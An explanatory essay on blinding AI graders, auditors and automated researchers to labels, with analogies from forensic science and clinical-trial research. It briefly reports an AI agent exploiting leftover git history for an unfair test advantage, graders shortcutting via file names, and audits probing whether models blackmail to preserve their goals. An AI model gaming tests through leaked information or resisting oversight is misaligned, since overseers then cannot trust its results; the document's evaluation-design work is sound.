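# Blinding AI investigators and graders to labels that invite shortcuts

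## What blinding hides, and from which AI systems

Blinding means withholding information from someone whose judgement it could sway. It is best known from drug trials, where the doctor who rates a patient's recovery does not learn whether the patient took the drug or a placebo. AI systems now do similar rating work. Suppose a company has trained a language model to refuse dangerous requests and wants to know whether the training worked. It collects transcripts of the model's conversations from before and after the training, and has a second AI system score each one for harmful behaviour. Along with the text, this grader receives each transcript's filename, such as "before_safety_training_017" or "after_safety_training_017".

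The grader can now reach a low harm score for the second file in two ways. It can read the conversation and find nothing harmful, or it can go by the file name, since a model should be less harmful after safety training than before. Both methods give the same score if the training worked, so the score doesn't show which one the grader used, but only reading the conversation can reveal that the training failed. Going by the file name is a shortcut, because it produces a plausible verdict without using the evidence the verdict should rest on. Popov (2026) tested this kind of cue in *Same Text, Different Filename* by sending AI graders identical texts under names such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude" and asking them to rate the writing out of ten.

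Renaming the files would solve much of the problem here. Other cases are harder, and which information to hide depends on the AI system's job.

### Graders, investigators and automated researchers

A grader, or judge, is an AI system or person who scores an output or a report. When the grader is a large language model (LLM), a program assembles a prompt from instructions, a rubric (a written account of what earns which mark) and the item to be graded, then extracts the score from the model's reply. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) includes a typical prompt. The grader receives twenty story constraints that another model picked from a larger pool, and rates the selection from 1 to 7 on four dimensions such as originality and coherence. It explains each mark in two or three sentences and returns everything in a fixed machine-readable format. The prompt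 omits the name of the model that made the selection, which the experimenters record separately.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also lists pairwise comparison, where the grader picks the better of two outputs, and reference-based grading, where the prompt includes a known good answer. Some teams use a panel of models, partly because a single LLM can give the same item different marks on different runs.

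An investigator, or auditor, examines a model to find out how it behaves and why. Unlike a grader, which starts from a finished text, an investigator has to provoke the behaviour first. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates this work. A researcher writes a seed instruction in ordinary language, for example to test whether a model will resort to blackmail to preserve its goals. An auditor model makes a plan and then plays every part except that of the model under test, which is called the target. It writes the target's standing instructions and the user's messages, invents software tools for the target, and makes up the results when the target calls them. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, a 2026 paper on making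 such audits more realistic, switched off rollback so that each audit left a single unbranched transcript. After the audit, a separate judge model scores the transcripts on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed the tool's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

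How much to tell the auditor beforehand is an open design choice. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) gave every auditor a description of the behaviour under study. Some also got past transcripts of the target and a tool that counted how many showed the behaviour. An auditor with that count already has some idea of what it is supposed to find.

In other audits the investigator has to identify a fault that nobody has described to it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have a planted behaviour, a hidden trait for auditors to find. Their investigator agent chats with the target and may have one other tool, such as the ability to write the opening words of the target's reply. After it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it must narrow its findings to ten predictions. An LLM classifier compares these with the true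 behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any of them matches. The agent knows from its instructions that a planted behaviour exists, so only the identity of that behaviour is hidden from it.

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set a team of Claude agents to work on training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. Each agent came up with ideas, trained models and analysed the results in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and posted its findings to a forum the other agents could read. An agent like this designs and runs the test, and may also interpret the outcome, so it can pick up information it should not have at more points.

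### Three kinds of label

A label names an item's answer, condition or source, rather than giving evidence about the item. Three kinds matter for AI evaluation. The ground truth is the answer used to score a verdict. The condition is the arm of the experiment an item belongs to, such as "after safety training" or, when an experiment compares several models, the name of the model that wrote the answer. The expected answer is the result that the user, the hypothesis or the literature suggests. If it is wrong, an evaluation that simply repeats it will be wrong too.

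| Role | Ground truth | Condition | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | A description of the planted behaviour left in a prompt or a stray file | A model name that marks the target as the altered model or the untouched control | A client's suspicion, or a seed instruction that names the fault to look for |
| Grader | An answer key in the grading prompt | A file name, column or author line that ties the item to one arm | The score that people usually get, or the result the user hopes for |
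| Automated researcher | Test answers stored in the sandbox | Arm names in its own data files and code | The hypothesis in its briefing, or published results from its training data |

An AI system can be blind to one label and still see another. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), a panel of LLM graders scored AI models' descriptions of video clips from a psychology test. The graders did not know which model had written each description. However, their prompt included the clip's condition, which human raters also received under the original protocol, and the average score of a human comparison group, which human raters did not receive. Describing these graders only as "blind" would therefore be accurate but misleading.

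Medicine has had the same trouble with the phrase "double blind". *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, advises authors not to use the phrase on its own and to state who was blinded. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) lists up to eleven groups that a trial might blind, from the patients to the people who write the paper, and treats blinding as a matter of degree.

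Whether a fact counts as a label also depends on the role. In *AuditBench*, the investigator must not have the true behaviour, but the classifier that checks the ten predictions needs it. A rough test is to replace the true value with a false one and ask whether the right verdict changes. An essay deserves the same mark under another author's name, so the name is a label for someone marking the writing. A summary may deserve a different mark if it is compared with a different source document, so the source is evidence. The experiments in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) use the same principle by varying, from prompt to prompt, a feature of each task that should not influence the correct answer.

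The test doesn't always give a clear answer. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) had an LLM rank genes as possible drug targets. Cuccarese points out that a disease's name evokes preconceptions about which genes matter, but also tells the model what the task is about. The protocol lets the analyst decide which columns to hide.

### What blinding is not

In a randomised trial, the person enrolling patients must not know whether the next patient will get the drug or a placebo, or they might hold back a frail patient until a placebo slot comes up. Trialists call this allocation concealment, and the CONSORT commentary warns against confusing it with blinding. Concealment prevents biased selection up to the moment of assignment and is always feasible, while blinding protects the measurements made afterwards and is sometimes impossible. An automated researcher that chooses test prompts for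 two models could introduce selection bias. If it knows that the next prompt will go to the safety-trained model, it can choose an easy one, and even perfectly blind grading will not remove that bias.

Holding out a test set hides the test items from whoever is developing a method, so they cannot tune the method to those items. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of small models. Each agent's briefing named the benchmarks that would determine its score but left out one further benchmark, and the operating system kept the agent from reaching that benchmark's data. Holding out a benchmark guards against methods that work only on the tests they were built for, but it does not hide the condition or the expected answer. The agents knew which trained models were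 their own and that they were aiming for a higher score. A separate evaluator did the scoring.

Wen and colleagues' set-up comes closer to true blinding. They gave the agents the training and test data but removed the correct answers from the sandbox. The agents sent their predictions to a remote service, which returned a score.

The third confusion comes from the word "blind" itself. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses it for a judge that lacks what it should check the output against. For school mathematics problems, this judge gets the worked solution without the problem statement. In one test of instruction-following, it gets the response without the instruction. The paper withholds this evidence to find out what a judge needs to be shown. Monaghan and colleagues say that any blinding technique must conceal the relevant information about the groups and must still let the assessor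 judge the outcome accurately. Withholding the problem statement fails the second condition. Blinding can remove evidence by mistake, because it is not always obvious in advance which information is a label and which is evidence.

A simple procedure can meet both conditions for a grader. In *SGHA* (2026), which compares methods for finding research problems, five LLM judges receive every candidate in the same format with the same rubric. The experimenters freeze all the candidates before judging starts, remove the names of the methods, and wait until all the scores are in to use the key that links candidates to methods.

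### Why an AI system is harder to blind than a person, and in one way easier

Covering the name on a tissue slide usually works because the pathologist has never heard of the patient. A language model, however, has absorbed a large share of the published literature and may have seen the item before. Cuccarese's protocol replaces gene names with codes such as "Gene_088". Each gene keeps its code across all the datasets so that the model can still connect them, and the column headings, units and numbers stay the same. But the model can still identify some genes from the numbers. A mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS, a famous cancer gene. Similarly, a company's market value and sector together identify most of the largest American firms. A specialist might make such inferences in one field, but a language model can make them in many. The analyst therefore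 has to decide which of the remaining features to rescale, group into bands or drop.

Metadata can also reveal labels, because an LLM receives file names and column headings in the same text as the content. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent grades answers in a spreadsheet that attributes them to different models, although a single model wrote them all. They note that a model could also come across biasing information by accident in a code base, or in what a chat service has stored about its user. Whether metadata reaches the model can depend on easily overlooked software. The service through which Popov reached the graders removed the names of uploaded files, so Popov had to write the file name into the prompt. Anyone who wants to blind a grader should therefore inspect the final prompt, since what the model receives may differ from what is in the folder of files.

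Tools can also expose a label, because an agent that can run commands can open nearby folders. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of past changes to a body of code) left over from earlier trials. Monaghan and colleagues mention human researchers who broke the blind by comparing pills or looking at restricted notes. A person who does this is deliberately breaking the rules, but an agent may do it while looking around its working directory, which is often what a good agent should do. All such routes are called leakage, which covers any way a label that was meant to stay hidden reaches the blinded party.

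The one advantage of an AI system is that its context, the text it is currently working from, can be erased. A doctor who has seen the allocation list cannot forget it, so measuring how that knowledge affects the ratings generally requires a second doctor, who will also differ from the first in other ways. With an LLM, the experimenter can open a new conversation and submit the same item with the label changed or removed. Popov sent each request in an independent conversation and had every grader judge every document 152 times under each file name, enough to separate the effect of the name from the ordinary variation between runs. Cuccarese also runs the blinded and unblinded versions of a task in separate sessions and compares the two rankings.

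A new session clears only what was in the context, though. Chen and colleagues started a new session for every round of their agents' work, but deliberately let each agent keep a memory file of what it had tried and how it had scored. In a blinded experiment, such a file could carry a label from one session into the next. A new session also doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so a grader that can recognise KRAS from a mutation frequency will still be able to in the next conversation.

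## Why knowing a label changes a verdict

### A verdict adds evidence to a prior

A grader that opens a transcript called "after_safety_training_017" can form an expectation before it reads a word. Statisticians call such an expectation a prior, and Bayes' rule describes how a rational reader combines it with what the transcript contains. The reader starts with the odds that the transcript is harmless, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable this text would be in a harmless conversation than in a harmful one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

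*log-odds after reading = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio*

The file name changes the first term but not the second. Suppose a grader with no label starts at even odds, while a grader that sees "after" starts at 4 to 1 in favour of harmless. Both read a borderline transcript that is twice as probable in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one. The first grader ends at 1 to 2, a 33% chance that the transcript is harmless, and marks it harmful. The second ends at 4 to 2, a 67% chance, and marks it harmless. If the transcript were 100 times as probable in a harmful conversation, the label would raise the chance that it is harmless only from 1% to 4%, and both graders would mark it harmful. The label adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases, so it changes the verdict only when the evidence is weak.

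Language models roughly follow this scheme. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) splits a model's choice between a text and a conflicting image into the same two terms, with a less reliable source contributing weaker evidence. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule when a tool or a user proposes an answer, much as a grading prompt might mention the expected one. The prior here is the model's leaning before it sees the proposal, which Bayes' rule would count at full weight. Nine models doing arithmetic gave it only 20% to 65% of that weight, so their initial leaning did less to offset a conflicting proposal than it should have.

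On logic problems, the models correctly rejected a proposed wrong answer when asked to check it, yet still used that answer 93 to 100% of the time in separate trials. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in graders that could use tools to inspect the evidence themselves. One false note from a supposed expert overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts.

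### How a label can improve the verdicts and ruin the study

A label that shifts a grader's prior may well shift it in the right direction. Suppose safety training works nine times in ten. When it works, 90% of the trained model's transcripts are harmless, and when it fails, only 10% are. A grader that marks every transcript labeled "after" as harmless without reading it will be right 82% of the time. A grader that reads carefully but never sees the label might be right 80% of the time, making it slightly less accurate on individual transcripts.

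But the company ran the study to learn whether this round of training worked. The careful grader will report harm in 26% of the "after" transcripts if the training worked and in 74% if it didn't, so the company can easily tell the two cases apart. The lazy grader will report no harm in either case, so the company learns nothing from its verdicts. It assumes from the file names that the training worked, which is what the company wanted to test.

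Forensic scientists have argued about this problem for years. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, calls it the criminalist's paradox. Suppose a fingerprint examiner is unsure about a smudged print, then learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object. Confessions are usually true, so an examiner who now reports a match is more likely to be right, but the match is weaker evidence for the court. Say a blind examiner wrongly matches prints from different fingers once in 10,000 comparisons. If hearing about confessions doubles that rate, a reported match carries half the evidential weight, other things being equal. If the rate rises to one in 1,000, the match loses 90% of its weight.

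The jury also ends up counting the confession twice, once directly and once through the examiner. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of several LLM graders, gives a formula that fails under this kind of double counting. Each verdict from a grader with accuracy *a* adds log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) to the log-odds or subtracts it from them. Starting from even odds, two graders who are each right 90% of the time and who agree therefore give odds of 81 to 1. The sum is valid only if the graders' errors are independent given the truth. If the second grader copied the first, the odds are still 9 to 1, but anyone who treats the verdicts as independent will believe they are 81 to 1.

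Thompson describes a case in which two weak pieces of evidence made each other seem stronger in this way. A Texas court convicted Josiah Sutton of rape based on the victim's identification and a DNA analyst's report that a mixed sample might include his DNA. The analyst knew about the identification before running the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result before testifying. Later DNA testing ruled Sutton out. Thompson thinks that knowing about the identification may have led the analyst to misread the first test.

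Kaye (2015) argues in *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests*, a blog post on forensic evidence, that a court needs to know how strong the scientific evidence is, and cannot work that out from a mixture of science and case gossip. This is a reason to reject a somewhat biased method even if it is more accurate overall, a trade-off statisticians accept for some estimators. Case information can also make validation studies hard to interpret. One study compared examiners' judgements of hairs under a microscope with DNA tests of the same hairs and found some agreement, but the examiners were not blind to other information about the cases, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from the hair.

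Similarly, if a developer checks an AI grader against human marks while the file names are visible, high agreement is only weak evidence that the grader can judge a transcript by its text.

### When grader errors cancel and when they do not

All graders make mistakes, including blind ones, and mistakes alone need not spoil a comparison. Two numbers describe a grader that passes or fails each output. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the pass rate that such a grader will report:

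*observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)*

The first term counts good outputs that the grader passes, and the second counts bad outputs that slip through. Collecting the terms that contain the true pass rate gives:

*observed pass rate = J × true pass rate + (1 − specificity)*

Here J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often.

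When a treated arm is compared with a control arm and the grader is equally accurate in both, the last term cancels in the subtraction, so the observed effect is J times the true effect. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, J is 0.85, and a true gain of 2.0 percentage points is observed as 1.7 points. The observed gain is too small but in the right direction, and dividing it by J recovers the true gain.

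The result changes if accuracy depends on the arm. Let the grader's sensitivity be lower by *d* in the treated arm, with specificity unchanged. The same subtraction now leaves an extra term:

*observed effect = J × true effect − d × treated pass rate*

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works through an example with these accuracies. The treated system has a true pass rate of 65%, up 2.0 points from the control system's 63%, and the grader is 3 points less sensitive to treated outputs. The observed effect is 0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a small loss. With 2,000 outputs in each arm, the expected counts are:

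| | Control arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 1,260 | 1,300 |
| Good outputs that the grader passes | 1,134 (90%) | 1,131 (87%) |
| Bad outputs | 740 | 700 |
| Bad outputs that the grader passes | 37 (5%) | 35 (5%) |
| Observed pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The treated system produced 40 more good outputs, but the grader passed three fewer of them. In this example, a loss of sensitivity above about 2.6 points reverses the sign of the measured effect.

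A larger sample does not help, because it reduces only the random error. For a variant with a true gain of 1.6 points and a control pass rate of 60%, Schultzberg finds that a test with 1,000 tasks per arm will show a loss 58% of the time. With 100,000 tasks per arm, the same formula gives a loss about 99% of the time, because the estimate clusters more tightly around −0.5 points. If the grader were equally accurate in both arms, the larger sample would reduce the chance of showing a loss from roughly 27% to almost zero.

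A label can easily make a grader's errors differ between arms. A grader that sees "after safety training" and leans towards "harmless" will pass more borderline transcripts in that arm, both harmless and harmful. This raises its sensitivity and lowers its specificity there, and both changes raise the observed pass rate. Suppose the training had no effect, 65% of transcripts are harmless in both arms, and the label shifts each measure by 3 points in the trained arm. The extra harmless transcripts passed add 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points and the extra harmful ones add 0.03 × 35 = 1.05, so the study reports a false gain of 3.0 points. If the grader also saw a label in the untrained arm and leaned towards "harmful" there, the gap would be larger.

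Hiding the label removes only the part of this error that the label causes. A grader may also be less accurate on outputs written in the treated system's style, or may favour text that resembles its own. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a grader's accuracy can differ between two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). Correcting both models' scores with the same estimate of the grader's accuracy put Gemma 33 points behind. The correction divides by J, and when J is small this also magnifies the error from assuming the grader is equally accurate on both models.

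The remedy is to have people mark a sample of outputs from both arms, which shows the grader's sensitivity and specificity in each. These people should not know which arm an output came from either, or their marks may contain the same bias. Without such a sample, we may be able to conclude little. In Schultzberg's example, if we know only that sensitivity and specificity might each differ by up to 3 points between the arms, the observed −0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

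### What no grader can recover

Withholding information that a grader needs can make a correct verdict impossible. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. If the prompt is the grader's only source of information about a case, the verdict can contain no more information about the case than the prompt does. A stronger model can make better use of the prompt, but it cannot recover a distinction that the prompt leaves out.

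*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gives the example of an AI assistant that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow the cost to be determined, although one gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. A grader that saw only the reply, which reads like sensible caution, found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The grader flagged the error as soon as it saw the passages. The same reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no price, and a grader that sees only the reply cannot tell which case it is judging.

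When a fact is removed from the prompt, the grader can't distinguish situations that differ only in that fact. The grader loses nothing it needs if every possible output would deserve the same verdict in all of those situations. For example, the experimenters can safely hide whether a transcript comes from before or after the training, because two identical transcripts deserve the same harm score either way. They can't safely hide whether a passage includes a price, because the same output can deserve a different verdict depending on whether it does.

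The theorem has limits as a practical guide. Graders can also draw on general knowledge, though it is less reliable, and a model that knows building costs might have doubted the reply without seeing the passages. The theorem also doesn't predict how much accuracy a grader will lose on a given task. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* combines the theorem with older ideas from control theory. Most of the paper's quantitative predictions from control theory failed, but withholding the source material did make graders less accurate.

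### Telling evidence from the claim under test

These arguments suggest a test for any information that might go into a grader's prompt. The prompt's writer first states the claim that the verdict is meant to check, such as "this transcript is harmful", and then asks whether the information helps the grader judge how probable the transcript would be if the claim were true, or if it were false. If so, it helps the grader weigh the evidence and belongs in the prompt. If it only changes the prior, which is how likely the claim is before anyone reads the transcript, it should stay out.

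The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* defines relevance for forensic examiners in the same way. An examiner may need to know that a fingerprint came from a curved surface, since curvature can explain a mismatch between two prints from the same finger. A confession is irrelevant because it gives no information about how the ridges should look. The news that a colleague has matched the suspect to a print on another object at the scene is irrelevant for the same reason, even though that match is fingerprint evidence and makes the suspect's presence more likely.

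A prior withheld from the grader can still be used by whoever acts on the grade. Thompson points out that a doctor making a final diagnosis should use everything known about the patient, while the specialist who reads one scan for that doctor should report what the scan shows. A company deciding whether to release a model can likewise combine a blind grader's scores with what it knows about the training. The company then counts the prior only once and can see how much of its confidence comes from the transcripts.

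Some information is both evidence and label. The Commission's example is a suspect's DNA profile, which an analyst needs for comparing the suspect with a crime-scene sample, but which can bias the analyst's earlier work of identifying the genetic types in that sample. Because these tasks happen in sequence, the problem can be solved by sequential unmasking, in which the analyst records a reading of the sample before seeing the suspect's profile. Kaye raises the harder case of information that is both relevant and biasing within a single task. The Commission took no view on this case, but Kaye suggests hiding the information if it adds little to the analysis and the risk of distortion is great.

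This harder case can arise in AI evaluations. Suppose the safety training taught the model to answer some dangerous requests with the code "R7", which hands the conversation to a human. A grader needs to know what the code means to tell whether "R7" is a refusal or an answer, but an explanation that mentions the training would also reveal which arm the transcript came from. The experimenters could have a program replace the code with a plain sentence such as "I am passing this conversation to a member of staff", which conveys the meaning without mentioning the training. If only the trained model ever hands conversations over, the grader may still guess the arm. The experimenters could then have it score the rest of the transcript first, explain the code, and have it score again, keeping both scores to see how much the explanation changed the verdict.

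## What clinical trials show about unblinded assessors

In theory, a label can make a real improvement look like a loss. Medical researchers have long tried to measure how much labels distort verdicts in practice.

Researchers have used two designs to study bias from unblinded assessors. In a paired comparison, blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same patients in the same trial. In a between-trial comparison, researchers collect trials of the same treatment and check whether those with blinded assessors report smaller benefits. Paired comparisons have mostly found a substantial bias. A large between-trial comparison published in 2020 found none on average, and it is still unclear why the results disagree.

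### A trial with two neurologists for every patient

*The Canadian cooperative trial of cyclophosphamide and plasma exchange* (Canadian Cooperative Multiple Sclerosis Study Group, 1991) tested two treatments on 168 people with worsening multiple sclerosis. One group received cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system, through a drip. Another took the drug by mouth and had weekly plasma exchange, which replaces the liquid part of the blood. A third group received placebo drugs and sham plasma exchange.

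Two neurologists followed each patient. The monitoring neurologist knew which treatment the patient was getting, and the evaluating neurologist did not. Both scored the patient's disability on a standard scale from 0 to 10. The main analysis used only the blinded scores and counted a treatment as a failure if the patient worsened by at least one point at two six-monthly assessments in a row. The failure rates were 35% with the drip, 32% with plasma exchange and 29% with placebo, so neither treatment seemed to help.

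Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues (1994), in *The impact of blinding on the results*, then looked at the unblinded neurologists' scores and found a statistically significant benefit from plasma exchange at 6, 12 and 24 months, but none from the drip. The patients' own beliefs did not seem to matter much, since those in the plasma exchange and placebo groups who had guessed their treatment correctly fared about the same as those who had not. Noseworthy and colleagues concluded that blinding the doctors had prevented a false positive.

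The trial is a popular example, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one of the two treatments appeared to have a benefit. The difference between the two sets of scores may also be due to chance, even if only one set shows a statistically significant effect. Testing for bias requires comparing the two effects directly, preferably across many trials.

### Pooling the paired comparisons

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, made that comparison for 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. The team excluded trials in which the assessors could see each other's results. It also excluded trials in which a blinded committee reviewed unblinded clinicians' verdicts, because such a committee often knows what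 the clinician decided. The team members who rated each trial's design worked from copies with the comparison between assessors blanked out, so that the results could not sway them.

The review measures bias with the ratio of odds ratios. Take an invented trial with 100 treated patients and 100 controls, in which the unblinded assessor records ten fewer failures among the treated patients:

| | Failures, treated | Failures, control | Odds ratio |
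|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessor | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | (40/60) ÷ (50/50) = 0.67 |
| Unblinded assessor | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | (30/70) ÷ (50/50) = 0.43 |

An odds ratio below 1 means the treatment reduced the odds of failure. Dividing the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one gives 0.43 ÷ 0.67 = 0.64. A value of 1 would mean both assessors saw the same effect, and a value below 1 means the unblinded assessor saw a larger benefit.

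The pooled figure for the 21 real trials was also 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe this as a 36% exaggeration, meaning that the unblinded odds ratio was on average 36% lower than the blinded one. The unblinded assessors were more optimistic in 15 of the trials.

Such a bias can exist even when the assessors usually agree. Suppose the two assessors in the invented trial also disagree about 34 other patients for reasons unrelated to the treatment. The unblinded assessor records nine failures as successes and nine successes as failures among the treated patients, and eight of each among the controls. These errors cancel, so the ratio is still 0.64. The assessors now disagree about 28% of treated patients and 16% of controls, and agree about 78% of patients overall. These match the median figures in the 12 real trials that had data on agreement.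 Most of the disagreement in those trials was probably noise, since reclassifying 3% of the patients in a typical trial would have been enough to remove the difference between the blinded and unblinded results.

The unblinded assessors in the real trials were lenient towards both arms, but more so towards the treated patients. In the treated arms they recorded 421 treatment failures where the blinded assessors recorded 649, which is 35% fewer. In the control arms they recorded 563 instead of 686, or 18% fewer. Equal leniency would have distorted the comparison much less. Schultzberg's worked example also involves unequal error, with a grader's sensitivity differing by three points between the arms.

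For the multiple sclerosis trial, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.81, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.61. Reclassifying two of 140 patients would have brought it to 1. The trial is therefore compatible with neurologists who were biased in either direction or not at all.

#### Scales and waiting times

Many outcomes are scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 16 trials with such outcomes and 2,854 patients. It measured each treatment effect as the difference between the arms divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average benefit was 0.34 standard deviations in the blinded ratings and 0.23 higher (interval 0.06 to 0.40) in the unblinded ratings. That is an exaggeration of 68%, though the interval runs from 14% to 230%.

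A bias of this size matters most when the true effect is small. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculate that it would inflate a large true effect of 0.8 standard deviations by 29%, but a small one of 0.2 by 115%.

The largest gap came from a trial of a wrinkle filler. Three investigators who judged photographs without knowing the treatment found a benefit of 0.47 standard deviations over collagen, the older filler. The investigators who had treated the patients, and who judged them in person, found a benefit of 1.57. Yet the wrinkle scale was considered consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement between raters. Training assessors until they agree therefore doesn't replace blinding, because they may all be biased in the same direction.

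The wrinkle trial also shows a weakness of paired comparisons. One set of assessors saw photographs and the other saw faces, so blinding was not the only difference between them. In the six trials where both sets used the same kind of procedure, the unblinded ratings added 0.09 standard deviations (the confidence interval includes zero). In the ten where the procedures differed, they added 0.30. The intervals overlap, so this may be chance, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear influence of any such factor. Still, some of the measured bias could come from comparing photographs or videos with live examinations.

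In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014) studied outcomes that record how long something takes, such as the time until a disease gets worse. They measured bias with a ratio of hazard ratios, which compare how fast events occur in each arm. This ratio is read like the ratio of odds ratios. Across 11 trials with 1,969 patients, it was 0.88, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.12, so they found no clear evidence of bias.

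That average combined two opposite patterns. Seven trials compared a new treatment with a standard control such as a placebo, and their ratio was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93), a bias in favour of the new treatment. The other four compared a new pill for an eye infection, cytomegalovirus retinitis, with a control that delivered the same drug through a drip. Their ratio was 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), a bias in favour of the control. The assessors may have trusted the drip more. If so, the bias favours whichever treatment the assessor expects to work, usually but not always the new one. The evidence for a reversal is weak, though, because the interval just includes 1.

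These three reviews are not independent confirmations. For example, the 2012 and 2013 reviews both include the multiple sclerosis trial and a trial of laser treatment for angina.

Individual trials also varied widely around these averages, with ratios from 0.02 to 14.4 in the 2012 review. Some assessors may have no preference, and others may try so hard not to favour the new treatment that they favour the control. The average doesn't show how large the bias was in a particular trial, or even its direction, so Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using 0.64 as a correction factor for an unblinded trial.

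### Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so most research on blinding compares different trials. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a review of strength training for older adults in which the average benefit was 0.88 standard deviations in 54 trials with unblinded assessors and 0.23 in 19 trials with blinded assessors. Bias could explain the gap, but the two sets of trials may also have differed in their patients, their exercises or how carefully the researchers ran them.

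A single review like this one cannot separate these explanations. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) tried to do better by combining many reviews in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, a project known as MetaBLIND. They started from 1,042 reviews published by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Many reviews contain meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same question, and the team selected those with at least one blinded and one unblinded trial. They estimated the ratio of odds ratios within each meta-analysis, so that they never compared trials of a heart drug with trials of an exercise programme, and then averaged across meta-analyses. The final dataset had 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials.

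Earlier studies had often compared "double-blind" trials with all others. Moustgaard and colleagues instead estimated the effect of blinding separately for patients, for carers such as doctors and nurses, and for assessors:

| Who was not blinded | Type of outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | Ratio of odds ratios (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by the patients themselves | 18 (132) | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
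| Patients | Reported by blinded assessors | 14 (95) | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Carers | Carers' decisions, such as readmission to hospital | 29 (173) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Carers | Reported by blinded assessors or patients | 13 (91) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
| Assessors | Subjective outcomes | 46 (397) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

None of the five estimates shows a clear effect. The intervals for patients are wide enough to allow a large bias. The interval for assessors is narrower and, taken at face value, rules out an average as extreme as 0.64. But this interval and the one from the 2012 review overlap from 0.86 to 0.96, so a modest bias would fit both.

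Moustgaard and colleagues, who include Hróbjartsson, were surprised by the result. They suggest that blinding may matter less than people believe, that comparisons between trials may be unreliable, or that the estimates may be too imprecise. They recommend that trialists keep blinding until someone repeats the study.

### Why the two designs may disagree

Trials that blind their assessors also tend to differ from other trials in other ways. In the MetaBLIND data, they had three times the odds of concealing the allocation properly and twice the odds of having complete outcome data. This confounding should make blinding look more important than it is, because the unblinded trials have other flaws that also inflate their results. But confounding could also hide the effect of blinding. Some trials imitate ordinary practice by taking almost any patient and not checking whether people keep to the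 treatment. These trials may find smaller benefits, and they may also be less likely to use blinding. If unblinded assessors multiplied the odds ratio by 0.80 and looser conditions multiplied it by 1.25, the two effects would cancel out, and the comparison would give a ratio of exactly 1.00 despite the bias.

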